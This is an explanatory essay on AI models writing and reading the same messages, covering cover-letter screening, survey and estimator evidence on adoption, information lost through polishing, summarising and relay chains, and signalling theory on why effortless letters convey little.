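# AI systems on both ends of human communication

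## What it means for a model to write and a model to read

Large language models (LLMs, or "models" for short) are programs, trained on large amounts of text, that can write, rewrite, summarise and judge text. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people began to use them for emails, job applications, grant proposals, scientific reviews and court filings. Recipients now use models too, to shorten, sort or score what they receive. Use is two-sided when models help both the sender to write a message and the receiver to understand it or decide on it.

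An applicant pastes a job advertisement and her CV into a chatbot and asks for a cover letter. She changes one sentence and sends it. The employer's software gives another model the letter and a list of what the employer is looking for, and prompts it to score the letter from 0 to 10. A recruiter opens only the letters that scored 8 or more. Hers scored 7, so nobody at the company reads it. The employer also can't learn much from the effort behind the letter, which used to be part of the reason for asking for one.

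Both models in this exchange did the same kind of computation. An LLM takes in some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Drafting, polishing, summarising and scoring differ in what goes in and what comes out:

- **Drafting:** a short request goes in and a long text comes out, so the model has to supply whatever the request left open.
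- **Polishing:** the sender's own draft goes in, with a request to improve it and keep the meaning. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, used the wording "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning."
- **Summarising:** a long text goes in and a short one comes out, and something has to go.
- **Scoring:** the text and the criteria go in and a number comes out. Chen and Chen also had a model do this, rating messages from 0 to 100 for qualities such as politeness.

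The score comes out of the same next-token prediction as the letter did. There is no separate measuring instrument behind it.

### Four cases, and the effect that needs both sides

Either a human or a model can write, and either a human or a model can read, which makes four cases. Suppose an employer could run the same group of applicants through all four and note the average score each time. The numbers here are invented:

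| | Human reads | Model reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Human writes** | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| **Model writes** | 5.2 | 5.6 |

With a human reader, letting a model write the letter adds 0.2 points. With a model reader it adds 0.8. The difference between those two gains is the interaction effect, the part of the outcome that appears only when both sides use a model:

(5.6 − 4.8) − (5.2 − 5.0) = 0.6

Working across the rows instead of down the columns gives the same number. So does comparing the two-sided case with what the one-sided effects predict. A model writer alone adds 0.2 and a model reader alone subtracts 0.2, so with no other effect the two-sided case would be 5.0, but it is 5.6.

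One-sided studies cannot detect this 0.6, however large or careful they are. A study in which people judge both kinds of letter fills in the left column, and a study in which people and models both score human-written letters fills in the top row. Together they cover three of the four cells. Researchers can only estimate the fourth, in which models score machine-written letters, by adding the two separate effects and assuming they don't interact. A study that uses only model readers to compare human-written and machine-written letters fills in the right column and finds a gain of 0.8. Not all of that gain can be attributed to models reading models, because 0.2 of it would have appeared with human readers too.

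The sign of an interaction effect does not settle whether it is good or bad. Here it means higher scores, which are not the same as better choices. To measure choices, the table would need a different outcome in its cells, such as how often the best applicant is shortlisted. The cells could also hold the hours of work saved. Andrew Usher made roughly this point about productivity in a comment on *AI Written, AI Read*, a cartoon post by Mair (2025) on the linguistics blog Language Log. Usher argued that each use of AI looks like an improvement on its own, yet the combination can be irrational, and neither side need know what the other is doing. With hours saved as the outcome, this is a claim that the interaction effect is negative, meaning that the two uses together save less time than the sum of their separate savings.

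### Degrees of use

Before ChatGPT existed, Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020) defined the term as communication between people in which a computational agent works on behalf of one of them "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to reach that person's goals. Chatting with Siri falls outside the definition because Siri doesn't represent another person. The paper sorts such systems along several dimensions, including magnitude (from fixing a spelling mistake to writing the whole message), autonomy (how much the system does without supervision) and role orientation (whether it works for the sender or the receiver).

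Hancock and colleagues noted that most tools of the time served senders, and they expected tools for receivers to catch up. Their definition still fits senders better. A model that scores a cover letter doesn't modify any content, and they deliberately excluded algorithms that rank or filter content, such as email filters. The employer's half of the exchange above is therefore a borderline case.

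A sender can use a model for correction, polishing or full drafting, in increasing order of how much the model contributes. Correction fixes spelling and grammar and leaves the wording alone. Polishing rewrites the sender's own draft. For example, Joyce Hatzidakis, a high school art teacher in California, scribbles out a note to parents, tells a chatbot what tone she wants, rereads the result and has it edited again if it is not quite right (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). She reports fewer complaints from parents. In full drafting, the sender supplies a few facts or points, and the model supplies the wording and often some of the content.

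People's own descriptions of their AI use are a poor guide to how much of a text has changed. Chen and Chen gave the same polishing request to several small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Qwen3-14B replaced 10% of the tokens in the original messages and Llama-3.1-8B replaced 36%. Across all the requests, from "grammar only" to "more professional", the figure ranged from 2% to 63%. When an applicant tells a survey that she "used AI", the model could have changed her letter by any amount in that range, or drafted all of it.

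Receivers also use models to different degrees. When a model summarizes, a person still decides, but from a shortened text. When it ranks, a person may look at the originals, in an order the model sets. When it decides, its output triggers the rejection and no person looks. A ranking can have the same effect as a decision. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 20, the other 380 are in practice rejected without a person reading their applications.

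### How common each side is

The best figures on general use come from surveys of American workers. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a separate survey of 38,375 adults, that 45% of workers used AI at least monthly.

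Writing is the most common use of AI at work. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) found that 51% of employees who used AI at work in the second quarter of 2026 used it for writing and editing. Since 52% of employees were users, that is about a quarter of all employees. In November, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) added that frequent users say they spend less time writing and searching than before. Gallup's categories are much less helpful for reading. For example, "email or communication management" could mean answering messages, summarising them or both.

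The broadest measurement of the texts themselves is now two years old. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 687,241 consumer complaints to a US financial regulator, 537,413 corporate press releases and other material. It attributed 17.7% of the complaint text to LLMs by August 2024. The share was 23.8% for press releases on the distribution service Newswire in September 2024, and 13.7% for press releases from United Nations country teams. For job postings in late 2023, it was roughly 5–10% among small firms and 3–4% overall. These figures cover the first wave of adoption and probably understate LLM use in late 2026.

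Employers' use of AI to screen applicants is harder to estimate because surveys disagree widely. SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, found in *The State of AI in HR 2026* that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting in December 2025. *Over half of firms are still holding off using AI for recruitment* (Hale, 2026) also indicates that a minority use it. Research by Ipsos and Google found that half of HR executives were using AI to hire, according to *Study: Half of HR Execs Using AI to Hire Top Talent* (Mallett, 2025). *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports 79%, from a poll by Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing tools. *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026) gives the highest figure.

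Much of the gap comes from what each survey counts. The Resume Genius question covered AI "somewhere in hiring or recruiting", and the answers were mostly about administrative and early-stage tasks. An employer that uses a chatbot to write a job advertisement is acting as a sender and has not screened anyone. A more relevant question is whether software rejects applicants. Workplace Journal's *AI now plays decisive role in hiring process, study finds* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,000 hiring managers said AI does so before anyone reviews them, though this too is a poll by a résumé company, MyPerfectResume.

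SHRM's figure seems the soundest for the share of *employers*, although its sample is unweighted. The share of *applications* that pass through AI screening is almost certainly higher, because large employers receive more applications and are more likely to use AI. According to SHRM, 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 staff used AI somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. In Ireland, The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) reports that AI filtering accounts for the vast majority of rejections.

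Automated screening is older than LLMs and does not necessarily involve them. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, in which more than 90% of those with recruitment software used it to filter or rank applicants. Much of that software matched keywords. When an employer in 2026 reports "AI screening", it may mean a language model that processes the whole letter or a filter that searches for the word "accountant".

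### How researchers estimate machine-written text

The figures from Liang and colleagues come from a population estimator, a method that estimates how much of a large collection a model wrote without judging any single document. It relies on the fact that models use some words more often than people do. Suppose a certain word appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and in 11 of every 1,000 machine-written ones, and that a new batch of complaints has it in 3 of every 1,000. If a share α of the batch is machine-written, then

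3 = (1 − α) × 1 + α × 11

and α is 0.2, or 20%. The real method pools many words and looks for the α that makes the observed text most probable.

The human frequencies come from text that predates ChatGPT, and the machine frequencies from comparable documents written by a model. For complaints, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes using one prompt to compress a real complaint into its underlying points and a second to expand those points into a full text. The fitted estimator then runs on samples of up to 2,000 documents a month.

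Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with a known share of machine-written complaints. It consistently overestimated that share by a small amount, reporting 1.8% when the true share was zero and 19.4% when it was 17.5%. Correcting for this would lower the 17.7% estimate for real complaints to about 16%, and the Newswire estimate to about 21%. The error in the other direction may be larger and is less well understood. The method cannot reliably detect machine text that a person has edited heavily, or text from models that imitate human writing well, so the researchers suggest treating their results as a lower bound. That is probably right, since the overestimate is only about two points, but nobody knows how much machine text the method misses.

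Estimated use rose sharply in 2023 and then levelled off. Because of the same limitation, this could mean that adoption had stalled or that newer models had become harder to recognise. The estimator also measures a share of sentences, so an 18% result could equally mean that 18% of complainants had a model write everything or that every complainant had a model rewrite about a fifth of the text.

Detecting whether a model wrote a particular letter is harder than estimating how many letters in a population are machine-written. A text detector is typically a classifier trained on human and machine examples, or a test of how predictable the text is to a language model. Its errors affect individuals. Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine-written letters and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Out of 1,000 letters, 200 of them machine-written, it flags 160 correctly and 40 wrongly, so one flagged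 applicant in five wrote the letter unaided. A population estimate can be corrected for a known error rate, but that rate doesn't help a detector's user identify the 40 people wrongly flagged. The errors are also unevenly spread. Earlier research that Liang and colleagues cite found that detectors sometimes mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for machine text.

Where a platform records AI use, researchers can count it without guesswork. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) used the logs of an online labour market with a built-in tool for writing cover letters, and found that workers used the tool for 16.8% of all bids. The logs give an exact count for that tool, but they miss letters written in ChatGPT and pasted in.

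### Why nobody has counted two-sided exchanges

All of these methods apply to writing. Reading leaves no trace in the text, so no estimator or detector can show whether a model summarised or scored a letter after it arrived. Evidence about the receiver's side comes only from surveys and company records, and outsiders rarely see the records. The ICO's *Key findings*, a review by Britain's data protection regulator of how employers automate recruitment, covered organisational processes but not outcomes for applicants.

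Multiplying the shares of people who use AI on each side doesn't reliably give the share of exchanges with AI on both. For example, two unusually well-matched surveys cover the British charity sector. CharityJob's *AI in Job Applications 2026* (2026) found that 64% of 3,207 candidates had used AI to help with an application, and the companion survey (CharityJob, 2026) found that 30% of 145 recruiters had used AI in recruitment. Multiplying gives 19%, but this holds only if candidates who use AI are no more likely than others to apply to recruiters who do. Without that assumption, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 30%. Even this range can't be read as a share of applications, because the surveys counted people who had *ever* used AI. The recruiters' most common uses also included writing job descriptions and interview questions, which don't involve reading what candidates send.

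A real count would require both the sender's and the receiver's records for the same message, but different companies usually hold these and have little reason to share them. Machine-learning conferences come closer than most settings because researchers can study the papers together with the reviews, but even there they can examine only what each party wrote.

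## What is lost between sender and reader: email and everyday messages

A message with a model at each end goes through four steps. The sender turns what she has in mind into a draft, a model rewrites the draft, the recipient's model shortens the result, and the recipient forms a belief from the short version. Write S for what the sender knows, wants or feels, M for her draft, R for the rewritten message, T for the summary and B for the recipient's belief:

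S → M → R → T → B

Every arrow can lose something. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, limits what the later arrows can do about it. It uses a quantity called mutual information, written I(S; M), which is the average amount by which knowing M reduces uncertainty about S, measured in bits. Suppose a sender is equally likely to be angry or calm. A draft that makes her mood obvious carries one bit about it. If a model turns the angry draft and the calm draft into the same courteous note, the note carries zero bits about her mood, and nothing anyone does to the note afterwards will bring the missing bit back. The general rule is the data processing inequality:

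I(S; B) ≤ I(S; T) ≤ I(S; R) ≤ I(S; M)

In words, no later step can add information about the sender's state.

The rule assumes that each step uses only the output of the previous step, but real tools often use other information too. An email assistant that can open a shared calendar may add that the sender is on leave on Friday, which her message didn't mention. If C stands for this outside context, the limit becomes I(S; T) ≤ I(S; R, C), so the summary can hold as much as the message and the calendar together. General knowledge helps less, because a model can use it to supply a typical reason for missing a meeting but not this sender's reason.

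The inequality also limits what a text contains, which is different from what a reader learns from it. Someone with 80 unread emails may learn more from three accurate lines than from a page they skim. A summary can therefore contain less than the message and still leave its reader better informed, depending on what it drops.

### Three bullets, 200 words, three bullets

In a hypothetical example, a project manager types three notes to her director and has a model turn them into an email of about 200 words. The director's email program then shortens it to three bullets.

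| Her notes | The email | The summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can't do Thurs, maybe Fri | "Unfortunately, a scheduling conflict prevents me from attending Thursday's review. I would be glad to meet on Friday instead." | Review moves to Friday because of a scheduling conflict |
| Prob. 5% over budget, one quote still to come | "We expect costs to exceed the budget by 5%, and the team is working closely with suppliers to limit the impact." | 5% over budget; team working with suppliers to cut costs |
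| Need your OK on test plan by Weds | "I would be grateful for your approval of the test plan by Wednesday, so that we can remain on schedule." | Approve test plan by Wednesday to keep project on schedule |

The rest of the email is a greeting, thanks for the director's continued support and an offer to answer questions. The summary leaves these out, which does no harm.

The days, the 5% and the request for approval reach the director unchanged. "Maybe", "probably" and the outstanding quote are lost, so he can't tell that the 5% might change. He also receives three claims that the manager never made: that she has a scheduling conflict, that the team is negotiating with suppliers, and that the project is on schedule. The first model added these to make the email sound complete, and the second copied them accurately. If the director asks next week how the supplier talks are going, the manager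 won't know what he means.

Without the summary, he might not have been misled. In the email, the sentence about suppliers appeared among stock phrases, and an experienced reader might have taken it for one. The summary gives it the same weight as the 5%. An interaction effect could arise here, because the misreading requires one model to write the filler and another to remove the surrounding text that marked it as filler.

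The length of the email is realistic. In *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), eight people wrote 24 emails with AI tools, averaging 201 words each. These were delicate messages, such as requests for a raise, so routine ones may well be shorter. One participant complained that LLMs always open with "I hope this message finds you well", and another reported consistently cutting the wordy explanations. Senders who edit like this remove much of the filler before the recipient sees it.

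### How polishing hides hostility

When a draft has a particular tone, which the manager's notes did not, polishing can remove much of it. Chen and Chen measured this loss with MEZZO, a set of tests that treats polishing as a channel between the sender's state and the reader's judgement of it. They used 33,841 English messages, including tweets, online comments, requests and reactions to news. Human annotators had already rated the originals for six social signals: emotion intensity, politeness, toxicity, irony, empathy and distress. Sentiment (positive or negative) and topic were the controls, because polishing should not change either.

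Four small open-weight models polished the messages. For comparison, Chen and Chen also translated every message into German and back, which changes the wording without trying to improve it. They then trained classifiers on human-written text to estimate each signal, and ran them on the original and the rewritten versions. Their main measure is retention:

retention = corr(reading of the polished message, annotated state) ÷ corr(reading of the original message, annotated state)

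The classifier's toxicity scores for the original messages had a rank correlation of 0.830 with the human ratings. After Llama-3.1-8B polished the messages, the correlation fell to 0.345. Retention is the ratio of the second correlation to the first, or 42%. The table gives retention when the model was asked simply to polish a message and keep its meaning.

| Signal | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Back-translation |
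| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 94% | 42% | 92% |
| Politeness | 97% | 67% | 89% |
| Distress | 101% | 86% | 98% |
| Emotion intensity | 98% | 93% | 93% |
| Empathy | 105% | 95% | 100% |
| Irony | 101% | 101% | 97% |
| Sentiment (control) | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Topic (control) | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Values above 100% mean that this particular classifier did slightly better on the polished text, which doesn't violate the data processing inequality. Most of the excess is within sampling error.

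Across fourteen combinations of rewriter and request, the loss grew roughly in proportion to the amount of rewriting. For each tenth of the text changed, retention fell by 9.7 points for toxicity, 7.8 for politeness, 2.5 for emotion intensity and 2.1 for distress. The other two signals and both controls lost less than one point each. The damage seems to come from making messages more polite, rather than from changing words in general. Back-translation changed 21% of the text, but toxicity retention fell by only 8 points, compared with the roughly 20 expected at that rate. Llama-3.1-8B deleted profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it and repeated punctuation from 84%, removing cues that show a reader how hostile someone is. It turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

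The most hostile messages changed most. Chen and Chen compare this to an audio compressor, which leaves quiet sounds alone and holds down loud ones. Up to a certain level of toxicity, a one-point rise in the original message's toxicity reading went with a 0.59-point rise in the polished version's. Above that level, it went with a rise of only 0.06, so polished messages from mildly and extremely hostile senders had nearly the same reading.

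Whether a reader can learn to correct for polishing depends on whether it causes a shift or a collapse. In a shift, every message becomes, say, two points more polite, and a reader who knows this can subtract two. In a collapse, different states produce the same text, so no correction can tell them apart. To separate the two effects, Chen and Chen retrained their classifiers on polished messages. For toxicity, the correlation rose from 0.345 to 0.533, which is 39% of the way back to 0.830. For politeness, the retrained classifier recovered 54% of the gap. They count the recovered part as shift and the rest as collapse, though a better classifier than theirs, which was limited in size and trained on at most 4,000 messages, might recover more. Telling an LLM reader that a model had polished the message, and asking it to judge the original writer, recovered only 6% of the toxicity gap.

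Chen and Chen also simulated a moderator who uses a classifier to rank senders by hostility when half of them polish their messages with Llama-3.1-8B. Among the most hostile tenth of senders, the moderator caught 73% of those who wrote unaided and 6% of those who polished. The ranking's overall quality fell from 0.89 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect, so a platform that monitored only that number would hardly notice how many hostile senders it was missing.

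It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary email. The 42%, 39%, 73% and 6% figures all describe Llama-3.1-8B, a small model and the worst of the four, while Qwen3-14B kept nearly everything. The results also depend heavily on the request. When Chen and Chen asked for a "more professional" message, a request office workers presumably make often, toxicity retention fell to 60% even for Qwen3-14B. When they asked for the writer's exact tone, Qwen3-14B changed only 2% of the text and kept all six signals. Larger commercial models can probably follow that instruction at least as well, but the study didn't include any.

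Senders also often want the rudeness removed. A customer who has a model calm down an angry complaint has usually decided that the company needn't know how angry he was. The company loses information, but both may prefer it that way. A moderator looking for threats, or a support team deciding whom to call back first, needs that information. Llama-3.1-8B made calm writers sound much more distressed and distressed writers only slightly more so, which makes it harder for a support team to tell them apart.

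Finally, only models read the polished text in MEZZO, since the human annotators saw only the originals. The study therefore omits one of the four cases in the previous section, where a model writes and a human reads. It shows that a loss occurs when models are on both sides, but not how much of that loss a human reader would have avoided.

### Summaries and the missing "maybe"

The manager's email also lost her uncertainty. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often this happens. They had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports. Another model then compared each rewrite with its source and judged which expressed more certainty, without being told which was which. Their measure, certainty distortion, is the share of rewrites that expressed either more or less certainty than the source.

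The rate ranged from 37.5% to 64% for plain paraphrases of scientific findings, and reached 75% for two models when they were asked to rewrite the finding as a newspaper would report it. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one X-ray report, the radiologist had offered a lung disease as a possible explanation, but the rewritten version presented it as the definite one.

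These percentages are less reliable than they look, because people don't agree very well about certainty either. When Belem and colleagues checked the judging model against 129 human annotators, agreement among the annotators was low. The model's judgments correlated better with the group's average opinion than a typical individual's did (0.47 against 0.34). This is good enough to trust the direction of the effect, but the exact rates are less trustworthy.

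Summarising produced fewer changes, but they were more one-sided. When the models summarised 500 academic abstracts, 15% to 25% of the claims that could be matched to the source had changed in certainty, with between 3 and 11 increases for every decrease. This is the closest available figure to a measured error rate for the director's three bullets, but it is only a rough guide, because abstracts hedge in more standard ways than emails do and Belem and colleagues had not fully validated the step that matches claims. There is much less evidence on the summaries that email programs and phones produce.

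Better models may not solve this by themselves. On newspaper-style rewrites, the distortion rate fell from 75% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56% with the larger Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. When an instruction to preserve certainty was added to two other cautions, the errors no longer leaned in one direction, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed the level of certainty.

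### When models rewrite each other's rewrites

Some messages go through many more steps than the manager's did. For example, a colleague forwards a summary, and someone else's assistant turns it into meeting notes. Researchers study this with a version of the children's game of telephone, in which a model rewrites a text, another copy of the model rewrites the result, and so on.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 human-written starting texts. For each property of the text, such as toxicity or length, they fitted a line:

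value at the end = a + b × value at the start

If b is close to 1, the starting text still matters after 50 steps. If b is 0, every chain ends in the same place. Perez and colleagues call that place an attractor, calculate its position as a ÷ (1 − b), and use 1 − b to measure the strength of the pull towards it. Toxicity had the strongest pull and quickly fell to almost nothing, which fits what Chen and Chen later found after a single polish. Among the instructions, rephrasing without changing the meaning produced the weakest pull and continuing the text produced the strongest.

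Facts can also change. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate news stories out of English and back up to 100 times. One story was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After 100 round trips through Thai, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it, and there was an explosion. Stories changed far less when the round trips were through French, and also when the prompts were stricter or the word choice was less random.

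A newer model loses facts in a more orderly way. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article containing 26 facts and details, and asked it to pass on "the important parts" to the next copy of the model. After 100 steps, about 9 of the 26 remained, in around 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but half of the hedges were gone after one step.

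Ghafouri and Ferrara also started chains from ten versions of one text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absurdly confident. The spread in expressed certainty shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6 on a ten-point scale. The confident versions became less certain and the tentative ones more certain, whereas Belem and colleagues saw mostly increases. The instructions and texts differed, so both results can be right. Either way, the reader becomes less able to tell a guess from a firm finding.

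People then read either the originals or the relayed versions. Readers of the original news article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, against 42% for readers of the relayed version. Yet people found the relayed sweetener texts more credible than the originals, so readers can't depend much on their own sense that a text is reliable.

Ghafouri and Ferrara found that an anxious post about changing jobs was still recognisably anxious in 96% of chains after 100 steps. When they then gave the model a single instruction to share the post with a human reader, the figure fell to 27%, mostly because the post now sounded hopeful.

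*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general decline. Zeng had models relay work instructions containing twelve facts over six steps, and told them to reissue the *complete* message. A strong model kept at least 97% of the facts in every format tested, and all of them when the prompt also asked for exact names and numbers. A very small model kept between 61% and 82%. Zeng argues that collapse requires either a weak model or a task that transforms the content, which means that a capable model loses facts mainly when its instructions allow it to. Drafting and summarising both transform content, so even a capable model may lose facts when doing them.

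Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway along the small model's chains, and the wrong name was still there at the end of 83% to 100% of them. This is another example of the data processing inequality, because no later copy could recover the right name from the message alone. Likewise, a summariser that sees only the manager's email cannot distinguish the sentence about supplier negotiations from her own.

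These chains suggest that when one model rewrites an email and another summarizes it, the two together probably lose no more than the sum of what each would lose alone. Suppose each would lose 10 facts in 100 on its own. If they lose facts independently, together they lose 19 rather than 20, because the same fact can't disappear twice. If they tend to drop the same kinds of facts, the total is lower still. Belem and colleagues found something like this when they had models paraphrase scientific findings repeatedly, with most of the distortion coming from the first rewrite. Errors did build up in X-ray reports, but less than in proportion to the number of rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised certainty in 20% of cases after one rewrite and 40% after five. A harmful interaction is more likely when the sender's model adds filler and the recipient's model reports it as a claim, but none of these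 experiments measured that.

### What recipients make of the sender

Recipients also judge from a message whether its sender is kind, careful or sincere. If people assumed that a model had written much of what they receive, they could at least discount its warmth. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested whether they do. They showed 647 Americans an email in one of four imagined situations. Some were told that the sender had written it alone, some that AI had generated it, and some that either was possible. The rest were told nothing.

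Zhu and Molnar set out what a consistent reader would do:

impression when unsure = p(human) × impression of a known human writer + p(AI) × impression of a known AI user

Suppose a reader would rate a sender 6 out of 7 for writing an email herself and 4 for having AI generate it. If the reader thinks the two are equally likely, the rating should be 5. In the experiment, disclosed AI use lowered people's opinion of the sender considerably, but participants who were told nothing rated senders almost exactly as if the senders had written every word. Participants who were reminded that AI might be involved still formed impressions that were too positive. Inexperience with AI doesn't explain this, since 46% of the participants had used it to write messages in the previous two weeks.

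*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with live conversations. It paired 438 people to discuss a policy issue by text message, and randomly gave both, one or neither of them "smart replies", the short suggested responses that messaging apps offer. The AI helped only with writing, not with reading. When a person's partner used more smart replies, that person rated the partner as more cooperative and felt closer to them, but the ratings went down when the person *believed* the partner was using more of them. These beliefs correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22), so some people who wrote everything themselves were rated lower because their partners suspected them of using AI.

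The first result is causal, because smart replies were randomly assigned. The second is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. People may suspect AI because a partner already seems cold. Smart replies were also only a few cheerful words at a time, much less than a whole email drafted by a model.

Recipients who object to AI-assisted messages may not be objecting to AI itself. Bingjie Liu and colleagues asked 208 people, according to the student newspaper The Lantern, to imagine that a friend named Taylor had help with a message to them. Whether the help came from AI or another person made no significant difference to how much effort people thought Taylor had made or how satisfied they were with the friendship, according to Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023). Liu interpreted the results to mean that effort matters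 more than efficiency between friends. A study of this size could have missed a modest difference.

In all three experiments, the recipients read the messages themselves. Someone who reads only a summary doesn't see the sender's wording, so they have even less evidence for judging whether the sender wrote the message.

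## Why effort in writing used to carry information

People who receive a message often care how much effort went into it, and they can have good reason to. A difficult action can reveal what sort of person took it if it would have been more difficult for another sort of person. Economists call such an action a costly signal. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when such signals inform an employer.

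### Two kinds of applicant

An employer can't observe how productive an applicant will be, and may not find out until long after hiring her, so Spence compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket. Some of what the employer can observe, such as age, is outside the applicant's control. She can change other characteristics, such as education, but doing so takes money, time or mental strain. Spence calls only these changeable characteristics "signals".

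In his example, members of Group I are worth 1 to the employer and members of Group II are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, and reaching level y costs Group I y but Group II only y/2. The employer believes that everyone who has reached some level y* is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Reaching y* therefore raises pay by 1. If y* is between 1 and 2, the raise is less than Group I's cost but more than Group II's, so only Group II reaches y*. The employer then finds that the people who reached y* are worth 2, and has no reason to change the belief.

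The condition for separation is:

cost to the able < gain from being believed < cost to the less able

Suppose that a carefully tailored cover letter takes an able applicant 10 units of effort and a less able one 30, and that being taken for able is worth 20 units to either. The able applicant writes the letter and comes out 10 ahead. The less able one would end up 10 behind, so he doesn't write it, and the employer can tell them apart. Now suppose that a model cuts the effort to 1 unit for both. Both write the letter, since each comes out 19 ahead if the employer still believes it, and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

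Neither a difference in effort nor a high level of effort is enough on its own. If the letter took the able applicant 2 units of effort and the other applicant 3, both would write it, because both figures are far below 20. If it took everyone 15 units, everyone would still write it.

### When the signal is noisy

Real applicants don't divide so neatly, because some able people are too busy to tailor a letter and some weak candidates write easily. Suppose that 30% of 1,000 applicants are able, and that 80% of the able and 20% of the rest send tailored letters. The employer receives 240 tailored letters from able applicants and 140 from the others. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the writer of a tailored letter is able:

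(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 63%

If models raise the two rates to 95% and 90%, the employer receives 285 tailored letters from able applicants and 630 from the others. The chance that the sender of a tailored letter is able then falls to 31%, compared with 30% for an applicant picked at random.

| | Before models | With models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants who send a tailored letter | 38% | 92% |
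| Chance of ability, given a tailored letter | 63% | 31% |
| Chance of ability, given no tailored letter | 10% | 18% |
| Information about ability, in bits | 0.24 | 0.005 |

A reader who doesn't know that the rates have changed will go on believing 63% when the truth is 31%. This may be why Zhu and Molnar's participants gave senders so much credit for their emails. Employers can find out about the change because they see how the people they hire turn out, but someone who receives a warm message from a friend gets no such correction. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that employers on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, came to value tailored applications much less after LLMs arrived.

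Applicants keep sending letters that convey almost nothing because leaving the letter out still lowers the employer's estimate, from 31% to 18% (third row of the table). Spence found a similar equilibrium, in which everyone meets an uninformative requirement because anyone who stopped would look worse than average. It lasts only while meeting the requirement is less of a burden than the penalty for ignoring it. If leaving out the letter hurts an applicant as much as 3 units of effort would, she won't spend 10 units writing one, but she will spend 1. Easier writing can therefore keep cover letters in use after they have stopped being useful.

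### Skill, ability and interest

A letter can signal skill at writing, ability at the job, or interest in this particular job; in the examples so far, "able" covers all three. In a column for Knowledge at Wharton, the economist Judd Kessler separates a candidate's quality from her interest and argues that AI degrades both signals, for different reasons.

Good prose in an application letter is now almost no evidence of writing skill, because a poor writer can get it from a model. Letters were always less direct evidence of ability at the job. An accountant who understands the vacancy knows which parts of her experience are relevant, and her letter used to show this. Now a model can make a passable selection from the advertisement and her CV. The employer can still check the facts in the CV, such as whether she held a post, because checking them doesn't depend on how much effort the writing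 took.

Interest follows a different condition, because a keen applicant doesn't necessarily write more easily than anyone else. She has more to gain:

gain to the indifferent < cost of the letter < gain to the keen

If a tailored letter takes every applicant an afternoon, and that time is worth 10 to each of them, someone who values the job at 20 will write the letter and someone who values it at 5 won't. Once a model cuts the time to an amount worth 1, both will. The letter showed interest in the job only because it was slow to write, so interest is probably the signal that models erase most thoroughly. Letters might still show some ability if able applicants are better at directing and correcting a model.

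Many personal messages signal interest through the time they take to write. A long letter of condolence shows that the writer gave up an evening for it. According to Zhu and Molnar, emotional strain and risk to reputation also make a message credible, and using a model removes these less easily than it saves time. Someone who sends an apology written by a chatbot, for example, has still admitted fault in writing.

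### What free messages can still convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and can't be checked. Such a message can still be informative if the sender has no reason to lie. In an example from *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), a company called Rayco wants to give Sally a demanding job if she is able and an undemanding one if she isn't. Sally wants the same, because the undemanding job would bore her if she is able and the demanding one would wear her out if she isn't. Rayco can therefore simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays more and performance is hard to monitor, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She will say she is able in either case, and Rayco learns nothing from her answer.

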